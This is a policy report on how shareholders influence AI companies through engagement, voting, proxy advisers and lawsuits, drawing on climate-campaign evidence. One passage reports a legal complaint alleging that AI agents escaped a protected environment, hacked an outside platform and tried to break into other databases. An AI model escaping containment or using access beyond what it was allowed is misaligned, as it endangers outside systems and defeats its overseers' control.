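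Investors also tend to engage with companies that will talk to them. One Federated Hermes fund focuses on small and medium-sized software companies, partly because their managers are easier to reach. The fund also argues that these companies decide how AI affects ordinary users. California's teachers' pension fund spoke to 18 companies in 2025 about AI's effect on jobs in industries such as restaurants and retail. Fidelity International discussed AI with 31 listed Australian companies, according to Hargreaves Lansdown. This work may well protect employees and customers, but very little of it involves the companies that could build a catastrophically dangerous model.

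### The coalition on ethical AI

The best-documented engagement with AI developers is a campaign organised by the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that assesses large companies. In September 2022, 32 investors began asking 44 technology companies to publish principles for the ethical use of AI. Within about a year and a half, 19 of the companies had done so, according to the alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025).

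In 2024 the investors also asked companies to show who oversaw AI, how the principles affected particular products, and how the company assessed its effects on human rights. By November 2025 the coalition had 64 investors, who managed $11.3 trillion. Of the 76 companies they had approached, 52 had replied in some way and 31 had agreed to a meeting.

Microsoft was the only one of the largest American technology companies to engage seriously. It shared detailed information and let investors speak to its chief responsible AI officer. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta did little more than acknowledge the letters. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train advanced AI, either stopped engaging or never started. Legal & General's account suggests these companies may still talk to a large shareholder on its own, but they evidently felt no need to answer a coalition.

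The coalition then published a company-by-company account of who had replied, a mild form of escalation. It recommends approaching boards directly and filing shareholder proposals at the most important companies that stay silent. It does not report voting as a group against any director. Its early success came from asking for something fairly easy, since it describes AI principles as a "safe" thing for a company to publish.

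### Did the coalition cause companies to publish principles?

Of the 200 companies that the World Benchmarking Alliance assesses, 44 had published AI principles in early 2023 and 71 had done so by September 2024. The alliance says that companies targeted by the investors' campaign were more likely to publish principles, and that some privately confirmed that the investors had prompted or hastened their decision. These confirmations are better evidence of the campaign's influence than the increase in numbers, though companies have a reason to tell shareholders that they listened to them.

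The count of 19 out of 44 companies is not enough to judge what the coalition achieved, because many companies would have published principles anyway. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the campaign began, and the European Union was writing its AI Act. Judging the coalition's effect would require knowing how many similar companies published principles without hearing from it. The investors could have measured this by choosing at random which companies to approach first.

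Individual cases also suggest that talking to investors and publishing principles are only loosely connected. Nine companies published principles for the first time in 2025, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*. Two of them, the chipmaker Analog Devices and the South African telephone company MTN, had never replied to the coalition. Uber and the chip companies ASML and TSMC talked to investors but had published no principles. These cases do not show that the campaign failed, since a company can be persuaded by a letter it never answers and a friendly conversation may take years to have an effect. For the same reasons, counting replies is a poor way to measure the campaign's influence.

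Progress also slowed as the requests became harder. Companies published nine new sets of principles in 2025, down from 19 the year before. Only 24 of the 200 companies explained how they governed AI internally, and none could show that it had thoroughly assessed how its AI systems affect human rights. Companies can also change their principles after publishing them, as Google did when it deleted its pledge on weapons.

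### How the largest index funds vote

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street manage most of the money in American index funds. An index fund has to hold the companies in its index, so its manager cannot sell its shares in a reckless company and must rely on voting and private talks instead. Each manager has staff who vote on behalf of most of its funds under a published policy.

Morningstar, a research firm, studied votes on 15 AI proposals at American companies in 2024 and the first part of 2025. BlackRock supported one of them, and Vanguard and State Street supported none, according to IPE (2025), a pensions magazine. On average, European managers in the study supported more than 75% of the proposals, and American managers supported 30%. Amundi, the largest European manager, and three others backed every AI proposal they voted on.

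Managers who opposed the proposals generally said that the company already published enough, was handling the risk well, or should not have to follow such a detailed request. These can be good reasons, and several of the proposed reports would have overlapped with existing ones. But the largest managers had not published their own view of good AI oversight, so companies and savers could not easily tell what sort of proposal those managers would support.

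The three managers' votes matter most at companies without a controlling founder. Together they own about a fifth of Microsoft, and they cast a larger share of the votes because many small shareholders don't vote. If they cast a quarter of the votes on the 2025 proposal about customers' misuse of AI, all against it, then switching their votes would have raised support from 26.3% to just over 51%, enough for it to pass.

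### When pressing a company becomes expensive

American disclosure rules give these managers a reason to be gentle with companies. Anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must report it to the SEC. An investor that is not trying to influence who controls the company can file a short form, Schedule 13G, and large institutions have weeks after the end of a quarter to file it. Other investors must file the much longer Schedule 13D, which describes their plans for the company, within five business days and update it within two business days of any important change.

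The long form would be a serious burden for a manager that owns more than 5% of many companies. The SEC's staff had indicated that an investor could normally talk to a company about social or environmental policy and still use the short form, but on 11 February 2025 they issued stricter guidance. An investor may still explain its views and how they affect its votes. But it may lose the right to use the short form if it presses for a particular change and states or implies that it will support directors only if the company agrees.

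Under the guidance, Vanguard could tell Amazon that it wants outside testing of advanced models, and could later vote against a director because there was none. But it would run a risk if it said in a meeting that it would vote against directors unless Amazon agreed. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly paused meetings with companies while their lawyers studied the guidance. They now have to be careful about the last steps of an ordinary engagement, which are often what makes a company pay attention.

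The guidance matters less to Norges Bank Investment Management or Legal & General, because they usually own less than 5% of a large American company. They can make more explicit threats, but they have fewer votes. Investors who work together also risk the SEC treating them as a group and adding up their shares. The World Benchmarking Alliance recommends that investors and campaigners pursue the same goals separately, because open coordination could "backfire" while regulators are hostile to collective pressure.

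### Proxy advisers and AI

The proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis each base their recommendations on a standard policy, though clients may ask for recommendations based on their own. Both advisers can also cast a fund's votes automatically.

The proxy adviser Glass Lewis added a section on AI to its US policy for 2025. It wants companies that develop or use AI to have strong internal rules and to disclose how the board oversees the technology. It generally makes recommendations on these grounds only when something has gone wrong, and may recommend voting against the directors responsible if poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders. San Francisco's pension fund uses almost the same words in its policy, so a weakness in the adviser's approach can easily spread to its clients.

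ISS has no comparable rule for voting against directors over AI, and it considers AI proposals case by case. For 2026 it extended that approach to proposals on human rights and several other social and environmental subjects, which it had generally supported before. That made its support less predictable for the many filers who present AI as a human rights issue.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, opened an investigation in November 2025 into how the proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis advise clients on climate and social proposals. The following month President Trump ordered federal agencies to curb the influence of proxy advisers, accusing them of putting politics before investors' returns. In January 2026 JPMorgan and Wells Fargo announced that they were replacing proxy advisers with their own AI systems, according to Majority Action.

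Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that it would stop offering its standard voting policy after the 2026 season and help each client develop its own. This could help proposals on AI risk, because a pension fund that cares about the subject will have to decide what it wants instead of accepting a default. But other funds may vote with management, and campaigners will have to persuade many institutions instead of one adviser.

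Some institutions will leave much of their voting work to software. Brian Daly, a senior SEC official, suggested in January 2026 that AI agents could produce a fund's voting recommendations and cast its votes. Majority Action warns that such systems may handle economy-wide risks badly if they are trained mainly on ordinary financial measures and past votes. A system trained on the largest American managers' voting records would have almost no examples of support for an AI proposal. It might also run on a model made by the company whose ballot it was evaluating.

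## Can shareholders use the courts over AI risk?

Shareholders can sue the directors of an AI company, but they will probably lose unless the directors made no effort to learn about serious dangers, knowingly ignored warnings or knowingly let the company break the law. A board that hears a warning, discusses it and releases the model anyway is usually safe from liability. No shareholder is known to have won a lawsuit over a dangerous AI model. The suits so far mostly concern copyright, privacy and exaggerated claims to investors.

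### The duty of oversight

A shareholder who thinks that directors have harmed a company can sue them on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit. Any money the directors pay goes to the company. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so the shareholder must first show that the directors could not make that decision fairly, for instance because at least half of them would probably be liable themselves. Many cases fail at this point.

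Directors' duty to oversee a company takes its name from Caremark, a healthcare firm whose shareholders sued in Delaware in the 1990s. According to Matera's *Algorithmic Oversight* (2026), directors can breach it by failing to set up a reasonable system for reporting problems, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it or respond to red flags. Either way, the shareholder must prove bad faith, so carelessness is not enough. The judge in Caremark called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff (*Duty of Oversight*, 2026).

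Directors who lose a lawsuit over failed oversight may have to pay damages personally. Company charters usually protect directors from damages for carelessness but cannot do so for disloyalty, and Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed in 2006 that disloyalty includes a failure of oversight, according to The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026).

The court made such claims somewhat easier in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell, whose board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss the subject. Managers had dealt with the regulators, but the court held that the board itself had to oversee a risk so central to the business. Model safety is probably just as central to a company like Anthropic or OpenAI. The argument is harder to make about Amazon, which also runs a huge retail business.

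Boeing's shareholders have sued over safety twice, with very different results. The first case followed two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A judge let it proceed, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. Boeing's insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it in 2021, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety expertise. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing plane over Portland, Oregon, because workers had not put its bolts back. Shareholders sued again, citing dozens of alleged red flags in reports to the board.

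The second case failed in August 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026). The complaint contained 95 pages describing routine reports to the directors, which the judge took as evidence that they were doing their job. The directors had also agreed to slow production to improve quality.

### A developer that ignored warnings

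No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). The earlier cases still give some idea of how a court would decide one. Suppose a developer's researchers find that a new model can help people make biological weapons, and the company later suffers heavy losses because someone uses the model to make one.

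| What the board did | Likely result of a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Never arranged to hear about such findings | A strong claim, as at Blue Bell |
| Received the findings but never discussed them | A plausible claim, if the warning was clear |
| Discussed the findings and released the model with extra safeguards | Probably dismissed, like the second Boeing case |
| Knowingly let the company break a law on AI safety | A strong claim, even if breaking the law was profitable |

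Most people who worry about AI have the third row in mind, where a board may read every test result and still decide to release a model because a rival is about to release a similar one. Judges treat this as a business decision. But directors are not free to break the law, as Larkin and colleagues note, so new safety laws would also make shareholder lawsuits more effective. For example, California passed a law in 2025 requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A board that knowingly let its company ignore its own framework would be much easier to sue than one that chose a weak framework.

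Directors could also argue that the warning was unclear. Bongiorno and colleagues point out that AI systems are often "black boxes" whose behaviour even their developers cannot explain, which makes monitoring harder. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Matera argues that this opacity affects the evidence that directors acted in good faith, but not the legal standard. He adds that AI systems increasingly determine which risks reach the board. If a developer used its own model to summarise safety reports, its directors might never have seen the worst ones.

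Even a successful suit would recover only the company's losses, such as fines and compensation, and only after an accident. Suits would help prevent a catastrophe mainly because directors who expect to be sued may take more care.

Settlements can also change how a board works. Alphabet settled a derivative suit over its antitrust violations in 2025 by promising to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to create a board committee on risk, according to press reports at the time. It set up the Risk and Compliance Committee that October. The suit probably changed the structure of Alphabet's board more than any shareholder proposal about AI has.

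### Finding out what directors knew

Before they sue, shareholders need evidence of what directors knew, because judges often dismiss cases before either side has to hand over documents. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets them inspect company records first if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Judges have sometimes ordered companies to produce directors' emails as well as formal papers.

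Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025. Shareholders can now generally see only a fixed list of documents, mainly the charter and bylaws, board and committee minutes, papers given to directors for their decisions, recent financial statements, and directors' independence questionnaires. They must describe their purpose and the records they want "with reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. If a company has no minutes, a judge can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. A judge can also order other records if the shareholder shows a compelling need.

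Being limited to board papers is a serious obstacle for shareholders of an AI developer, where researchers may raise their worries in chat messages that never reach the board. A shareholder might see a safety summary that directors received, but not the messages complaining that it left out the worst result. In 2023 OpenAI's directors thought Sam Altman had misled them about whether a product needed a safety review. Board papers alone might not have revealed that to a shareholder.

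The narrower right also makes formal records more important. Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* describes board records as the main evidence for both the plaintiff and the company. A careful company will therefore make sure its minutes mention safety. This may lead directors to discuss safety properly, or it may improve only the minutes.

### Have the 2026 break-ins led to shareholder suits?

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a supposedly protected environment and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI did not notice for days. It also describes other AI agents' attempts to get into a university's digital library and an Australian government health database. The fund filed the complaint with Public Citizen and two other groups that are not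 suing as shareholders.

No shareholder suit over these break-ins seems to have become public. The companies have probably not yet lost enough money from them to make a case worth bringing. A derivative plaintiff must also have owned shares at the time of the alleged misconduct, so people who first bought Anthropic shares in November generally cannot sue over its decisions that summer. However, the break-ins are now a well-publicised red flag, and directors who did nothing about them would be in a weak position if a similar failure later caused a disaster.

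Shareholders are already suing over the data used to train AI. On 11 November 2026, Phil Rosen sued 13 of Alphabet's directors and officers, alleging that Google trained its models on pirated works and collected people's voiceprints (Bot Mutiny, *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training*, 2026). The complaint connects these practices to $169.6 billion of share buybacks, made while investors allegedly did not know the risks (Rijo, *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*, 2026). Apple's directors face a similar claim about copyright (Law360, *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*).

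These plaintiffs have not yet proved anything, but their cases fit the oversight doctrine well because they allege that directors ignored clear laws. Meta's directors faced a comparable $8 billion claim over users' privacy, which went to trial in July 2025. It was perhaps the first oversight claim involving a public company's director to reach trial, according to Columbia Law School's *duty of oversight* page. The parties settled on the second day, reportedly for $190 million.

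### McRitchie v. Zuckerberg

James McRitchie, the investor who defends the SEC's rule on shareholder proposals, sued Meta's directors in 2022 to try to turn the universal owner argument into a legal duty. He argued that because most shareholders are diversified, directors who owe duties to "stockholders" must protect those stockholders' whole portfolios, so Meta's board should not increase Meta's profits by doing greater damage elsewhere.

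McRitchie said Meta had done this by putting users' engagement ahead of their safety. He cited internal research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls, and noted that Meta had highlighted $5 billion of safety spending while using $44 billion to buy back shares in 2021. He also argued that Mark Zuckerberg had a conflict of interest because so much of his wealth was in Meta. If the court had agreed, Meta's leaders would have had to prove that their decisions were fair to diversified shareholders.

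In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Meta did not deny that it put its own value first, but argued that Delaware law required it to. The judge, Laster (2024), agreed. He found that Delaware's highest court had always assumed that directors serve shareholders as investors in that particular company, and that he had no power to change this.

Laster took the harm to outsiders seriously but thought corporate law was a poor way to prevent it. If Delaware imposed strict social duties, companies could reincorporate in another state, while regulation would bind them wherever they incorporated. He also cited the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who warn that competing companies with the same owners might cut output and raise prices, which would help those owners' portfolios but hurt customers. People worried about an AI race might welcome some reduction in output from AI companies, but a judge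 could not easily tell whether two developers had slowed down to test their models or to charge more for them.

The ruling still allows directors to pay for precautions they believe will protect the company's long-term value, and courts will rarely question that judgement. It also lets companies add to their charters a duty to diversified investors or a ban on harmful lines of business. But a charter amendment needs board approval and a shareholder vote, so Meta could adopt one only with Zuckerberg's support. Laster also stressed that directors cannot loyally seek profit by knowingly breaking the law.

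### Enforcing a public benefit

Directors of public benefit corporations such as OpenAI and Anthropic must balance profit against the interests of people outside the company. Section 367 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter lets shareholders sue to enforce this duty if they together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

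Going public made this right far cheaper to obtain at Anthropic. Shareholders needed $2 million of stock (about 24,100 shares at the offering price of $83) rather than 2% of the company, which was worth about $30 billion at its valuation of $1.5 trillion. Four hundred people with $5,000 each could meet the threshold together. OpenAI is still private, so its shareholders would need 2%, which would cost about $17 billion at its March 2026 valuation. Anthropic's trust may be unable to sue because its special shares have almost no market value, but it can replace most of the directors.

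Winning a lawsuit would be much harder than qualifying to bring one. The law protects a director's decision if it was informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself count as a conflict. If Anthropic's directors read a worrying test result and decided that releasing the model would still benefit humanity, they would almost certainly win in court. Directors who got the balance wrong would not usually have to pay damages unless they had a conflict or the charter provides otherwise. A shareholder would have a better case if the directors had approved a release without looking at the safety tests.

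No suit to enforce this balance is known to have succeeded. In the most relevant recent case, *Drakes Landing*, investors wanted directors to give more weight to their financial interests. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that was short of cash, had accepted funding that raised two lenders' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders argued that the directors should have looked harder for a better deal. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) reports that the court dismissed the case in July 2026 and held that directors of public benefit corporations need not seek the highest price above all else.

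The shareholders had accepted that the directors were independent and had not challenged how they balanced the different interests, so the court did not test that balance. Even so, under the ruling investors would struggle to sue a board for giving up profit to delay a dangerous model, and the same protection would cover a board that chose to release it.

### Misleading statements about AI

In a securities fraud suit, investors seek compensation for their own losses after a company misleads them. They generally have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made an important false or misleading statement, and that they lost money when the truth came out. They do not have to show that the directors ran the company badly. Investors who buy in a public offering can sue the company over important errors in its registration statement without proving intent.

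Investors filed 15 AI-related class actions in the United States in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023, and another 12 in the first half of 2025, according to *Board Fiduciary Duty in the AI Era* (Sneider, 2026). Many concern "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates what its AI can do. In January 2025 the SEC brought such a case against Presto Automation, which had overstated how well its software took orders at drive-through restaurants without human help.

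The same law could apply to a developer that falsely told investors it tested every model for dangerous abilities. Warnings are a partial defence, because investors can hardly complain that a company hid a danger it described in its prospectus. Anthropic's filing had more than 90 pages of warnings, including one about existential risks, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. But a company can still mislead investors by saying that something might happen when it already has. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle a case like this, after it warned of possible privacy problems without revealing a flaw it had already found in its Google+ social network. A developer that described an AI break-in as merely possible after its own models had carried one out would run a similar risk.

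These suits encourage companies to tell the truth about their safety work but do not require the work to be good. A company that promises to test its models for six months can face a lawsuit if it stops after three. Investors have much less to sue over if a company promises nothing, so lawyers may advise companies to make fewer commitments.

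## How often does shareholder pressure work on other issues?

In one well-known study of private engagement, investors got what they asked for in about a fifth of cases. In another, they succeeded in about half, though an improvement to a company's written policy could count as success. Researchers have studied climate change the most, but they still disagree about whether shareholder pressure has reduced companies' emissions or mainly led to promises to reduce them.

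### Private talks

*Active Ownership* (2015), by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, examines the records of a large institutional investor that raised 2,152 matters with 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. The companies made the change the investor wanted in 18% of cases, usually after two or three approaches. The median successful request took a year. Requests about corporate governance succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 13% for environmental and social requests. Companies agreed more often if they had a reputation to protect, could afford the change, or had already given the same investor something it wanted.

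When a request succeeded, the company's shares beat those of similar-sized companies by 7.1% over the year after the first contact. Failed requests had no effect on the share price. Investors like this result because it suggests that good behaviour is profitable, but the requests may not have caused the gain. The investor tended to pick companies that were doing badly, and the ones that agreed to change may have had managers who were already turning the business around.

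In *Coordinated Engagements*, Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2026) studied joint projects that PRI, the investor network, organised from 2007 onwards. They found that 52.7% of 1,077 engagements succeeded. In their earlier data, joint efforts on environmental and social issues had succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 2.8% for solo efforts.

The success rate was between 23% and 31% higher when one investor led the project, and leaders did better with companies from their own country. PRI decided which projects had leaders, so investors could not volunteer to lead the easy ones. However, no project had a leader before 2010 and nearly all did from mid-2012, so something else that changed in those years may explain part of the difference. Dimson and colleagues thought it unlikely that investors had just become better with practice.

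### Who decides what counts as success?

PRI and the participating investors defined success for each project. Many projects scored every company before and after the engagement, and recorded a success if the score went up. A company that rose from 40 to 41 would count the same as one that rose from 40 to 90. In one project, on corporate climate lobbying, every company counted as a success. Dimson and colleagues attribute this to worldwide support for limiting global warming. If so, the investors may deserve little of the credit.

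Fund managers also gain from appearing to succeed, because clients gave them more money to manage after successful engagements. PRI kept the records in this study, which left managers less room to exaggerate than when they assess their own engagements in yearly stewardship reports.

Investors may also choose companies that were going to improve anyway. PRI's targets already had better environmental and social ratings than similar companies. *Incident-Driven ESG Engagement* (Liang, Sun and Tham, 2026) found that a large European asset manager was more likely to approach a company after a scandal there or at a competitor. Companies tend to make some reforms after a scandal whether or not an investor contacts them, so a simple before-and-after comparison will overstate the investor's influence.

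Shareholder pressure is also often counted as successful when a company has only promised to change. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) studied companies that had pledged to reach net zero emissions by mid-century and found little evidence of large or immediate cuts afterwards. The cuts may still come, but most of the executives who made the pledges will have retired before anyone can check whether their companies met them.

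### Have investors reduced emissions?

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street seem to have had a small effect on companies' carbon emissions. *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Azar, Duro and colleagues, 2020) compared the three managers' holdings with the emissions of about 8,000 companies. Among companies in the main MSCI share index, a fairly large increase in the managers' combined stake (one standard deviation) went with emissions about 2% lower. Index funds might simply own more of the cleaner companies, so the paper also looked at companies near the border between two American indexes, and emissions fell there too. Chance largely decides which of the two indexes these companies join, and therefore how much of them the three managers buy.

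A later study by François Derrien and three colleagues used BlackRock's records of nearly 6,000 conversations about climate risk between 2020 and 2023. According to their article for the European Corporate Governance Institute, *Can shareholder engagement drive meaningful corporate climate action*, companies that BlackRock spoke to cut emissions from their own operations and purchased energy by 7.5% a year more than comparable companies over the next two years. Emissions from their suppliers and customers did not change. BlackRock put less public pressure on the companies it was talking to, as it was more likely to vote for their directors and less likely to vote for climate proposals there.

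The evidence on Climate Action 100+, the largest investor coalition on climate change, is less encouraging. It began in 2017, and by 2023 its members owned an average of 19.5% of the companies it targeted. The coalition's *Progress Update 2025* (2026) cites emerging evidence that companies under such long-term pressure are moving faster on their emissions goals. Hastreiter (2026) tested this in *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?* and found no significant effect on what companies disclosed or on their emissions per unit of output. Companies did set more ambitious targets for the medium and long term, though not for the next few years.

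Hastreiter's most useful finding is that the improvement in emissions targets came mainly from 61 companies that the coalition added without publishing a clear rule for choosing them. It had picked the first 100 mechanically, by size of emissions. Perhaps investors had chosen companies that were already about to set targets, in which case the coalition achieved almost nothing, or perhaps they were good at spotting which companies they could persuade. Hastreiter works for a research centre that supplies the coalition with data, so he had no obvious motive to find that it had failed.

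Another recent study, by Kevin Chuah and colleagues, did find that the targeted companies reduced their emissions, especially in countries with more climate laws. Hastreiter objects that the study measured emissions relative to revenue, which rises and falls with the oil price for oil companies, and that it left out the emissions from burning the oil.

Funds that advertise themselves as socially responsible have even fewer results to show. *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* (Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues, 2023) tracked 18 measures of company conduct from 2010 to 2019, including pollution, workplace injuries and employee satisfaction. These funds did buy shares in companies that behaved better. To test whether they also improved those companies, the study used star ratings that the research firm Morningstar gives to funds. A fund that barely earns an extra star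 receives more money than a nearly identical fund that just misses it, and it spends the money on more shares. The companies whose shares it bought did not behave any better, even three years later. This was also true of the 81% of funds that claimed to engage with companies.

The strongest evidence of cause and effect comes from an experiment reported in *The Impact of Climate Engagement* (Heeb and Kölbel, 2025). In February 2022 the chief executive of an index provider wrote to the chairs of 300 companies, chosen at random from 1,227 that had no climate target approved by an outside body. The letter reminded them that, under a published rule, companies without such a target would gradually lose their place in the provider's climate indexes. A year later, 21.0% of the companies that received the letter had set or promised a target, compared with 15.7% of the rest. After two years the gap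 was 6.4 percentage points, or about 19 extra companies.

The latest summary of their working paper, *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action*, first posted in 2024, also reports that the letters cut companies' reported emissions by about 18% after four years. That is surprisingly large, because even if the 19 extra companies that set targets had stopped emitting altogether, emissions across the 300 would have fallen by only about 6%, assuming companies of similar size. So either the letters also affected companies that set no extra target, or 18% is an overestimate. The effect on targets is easier to believe, and the provider achieved it by sending 300 letters.

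These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. An oil company that cleans up its own wells while selling more oil will look like a success in a study that measures the first and a failure in one that measures the second. ExxonMobil has done roughly that since shareholders replaced a quarter of its board.

### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

In May 2021 a new hedge fund called Engine No. 1 won three of the twelve seats on Exxon's board while owning only 0.02% of the company, a stake worth about $35 million.

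Exxon was easy to criticise. Over the previous decade it had lost half its market value and its net debt had grown from $8 billion to $63 billion, according to *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (Van Wert, 2021). In December 2020 Engine No. 1 demanded four new directors, more discipline over long-term spending, a strategy for creating value sustainably, and a change in how Exxon rewarded its managers (Engine No. 1, *Schedule 14A*, 2020).

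Its argument was mostly about money, so an investor with no interest in the climate could agree with nearly all of it. Exxon was investing in oil that would be profitable only above $87 a barrel, while its rivals' projects broke even at $47 to $60. If governments restricted fossil fuels, Exxon's oil would be among the first to become worthless. Yet the company planned to put just $3 billion, or 2.4% of its investment up to 2025, into hydrogen and carbon capture. None of Exxon's independent directors had experience in the oil and gas industry, and shareholders had not been able to meet them.

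The California teachers' pension fund, which owned more than $300 million of Exxon's shares, backed the campaign on the day it became public. Charlie Penner, who ran the campaign, then held over a hundred meetings with institutions. Exxon responded by appointing three new directors, which won over the hedge fund D.E. Shaw but not enough other shareholders. The table combines the certified vote in ExxonMobil's *Form 8-K/A* (2021) with Van Wert's account of who supported whom. The pension funds in the table are the two large Californian ones and New York State's.

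| Engine No. 1's candidate | Votes for | Main supporters | Elected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaisa Hietala | 1,511 million | ISS, BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street, pension funds | Yes |
| Gregory Goff | 1,426 million | ISS, Glass Lewis, BlackRock, Vanguard, pension funds | Yes |
| Alexander Karsner | 1,218 million | ISS, Glass Lewis, BlackRock, State Street, pension funds | Yes |
| Anders Runevad | 295 million | Pension funds | No |

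The large index fund managers decided the result. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street held about 21% of the shares and close to 30% of the votes cast. Karsner finished only 73 million votes ahead of the best-placed loser. He would have lost without BlackRock, whose 6.6% stake, reported in Bloomberg's *Exxon CEO Is Dealt Stinging Setback at Hands of New Activist*, came to about 280 million shares. Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021) points out that the campaign also overcame an unusually large number of small investors, who reportedly held 40% of Exxon and usually side with management.

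Also that day, a proposal for a report on Exxon's climate lobbying passed with 64.2% of the vote, while one for a report on its environmental spending got 5.3%. Van Wert concludes that climate issues did much better when filers presented them as questions about how the company was run.

Exxon then produced more oil and gas. In May 2024 it completed a $60 billion purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, a large producer in the Permian Basin of Texas. Exxon's output in the basin rose from 500,000 barrels a day at the time of the campaign to 1.3 million after the purchase, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Revolution That Wasn’t* (2024). It reached 1.6 million in 2025, according to ExxonMobil. The company's total output that year, 4.7 million barrels a day, was its highest in more than 40 years. It invested about $29 billion that year, according to Oil & Gas Journal's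 *ExxonMobil post 2025 earnings of $28.8 billion*, compared with an average of $25 billion a year in the plan that Engine No. 1 had attacked.

The three new directors did not stop the Pioneer deal. A spokesman for the fund defended the deal, saying the world still needed oil and gas in the short term. The fund's founder said he had never thought of himself as an activist.

Some climate investors still think the campaign worked. Andrew Logan of Ceres told Sustainable Investor that Exxon had refused for 20 years to set even a simple emissions target, but had since promised net zero emissions from its own Permian operations by 2030. It had also hired senior people from outside, including its finance chief. Exxon later planned up to $30 billion of lower-emission investment between 2025 and 2030, compared with $3 billion in its earlier plan. These changes are real, but burning the extra oil will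 do far more damage than cleaner wells can prevent.

Exxon might have grown even faster under the old board, but the campaign's main argument probably stopped persuading investors. In 2021 they thought that drilling less would make them richer. When the oil price jumped, drilling more did, and most of the shareholders who had voted for Karsner had no financial reason to object. The campaign's three directors could not have outvoted the other nine anyway.

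### Which of these conditions hold at AI companies?

A financial case helps on many issues, as it did at Exxon. *Private Shareholder Engagements on Material ESG Issues*, a study of 2,465 companies, found that requests bearing on a company's finances succeeded more often than others. That gives AI campaigns about privacy better prospects than those about catastrophe. A crash in AI share prices would make directors much easier to attack, but the resulting campaign would probably be about wasted money. If it brought in new directors who decided that releasing models faster would restore profits, safety could get worse.

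Most AI developers clearly do not meet the condition that votes be dispersed. Exxon has one class of common stock, so institutions with a majority of the votes cast could replace directors against management's wishes. Among the leading AI companies, institutions could do this only at Microsoft and Amazon.

Large holders also lose much of their voting power where founders have extra votes. Climate Action 100+ members together held an average of 19.5% of their target companies' shares. A coalition with the same percentage of Alphabet's Class A shares would have about 8% of the votes. The climate coalition achieved little even where its members' shares carried full voting power. Investors could still copy what worked at PRI by putting one well-informed investor, preferably American, in charge of talks with each developer. The largest American managers would have to do this carefully because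 of the SEC's 2025 guidance.

Founder control may make shareholders appear more supportive of AI safety than they are. Heath and colleagues cite research by Michaely, Ordonez-Calafi and Rubio, who found that socially responsible funds vote for environmental and social proposals that are unlikely to pass, but against them when their own votes could decide the result. AI proposals at Alphabet and Meta cannot pass if the founders oppose them, so a fund can vote for one the founders oppose knowing it will fail. This might also help explain why the request about AI training data won much more support from independent shareholders at those companies than at Microsoft. Socially responsible funds hold too few shares to explain the whole gap, but other investors may vote in the same way.

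Modest requests depend less on votes, because a founder can grant them without giving up control. The letter experiment is the most promising model for such requests. An index provider could publish a rule that it will drop any AI developer that does not let outsiders test its models before release, and then write to each developer's chair about the rule. An outside body would have to judge which developers passed, as one did for climate targets in the experiment, but a useful standard is harder to write for AI testing. The provider would also have to be willing to exclude some of the world's largest companies, which most investors would be reluctant to go without.

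## Has shareholder pressure changed what AI companies do?

Shareholders have helped persuade technology companies to publish more about AI and to adopt human rights policies. But there is no public record of shareholders alone getting a leading AI company to stop selling a product or to build a model differently. Amazon and Microsoft have both restricted sales that shareholders had complained about, but other people probably had more influence in both cases.

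### How to tell who caused a change

Investors deserve more credit for a change if they asked for it first, the company says they influenced it, nobody else was pushing hard for the same thing, and the change lasted.

Asking first proves less than it seems to. In the experiment with letters about climate targets, 21.0% of the companies that received a letter acted within a year, but so did 15.7% of the others. The letters therefore explain only about a quarter of the apparent successes. More generally, if a company makes a change with probability *p* when investors ask and *q* when they don't, the share of apparent successes that investors caused is

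(*p* − *q*) / *p*

Nobody can observe how likely a single company was to make a change without shareholder pressure. The best substitute is to look at who else was demanding the change and whether similar companies made it without their shareholders asking.

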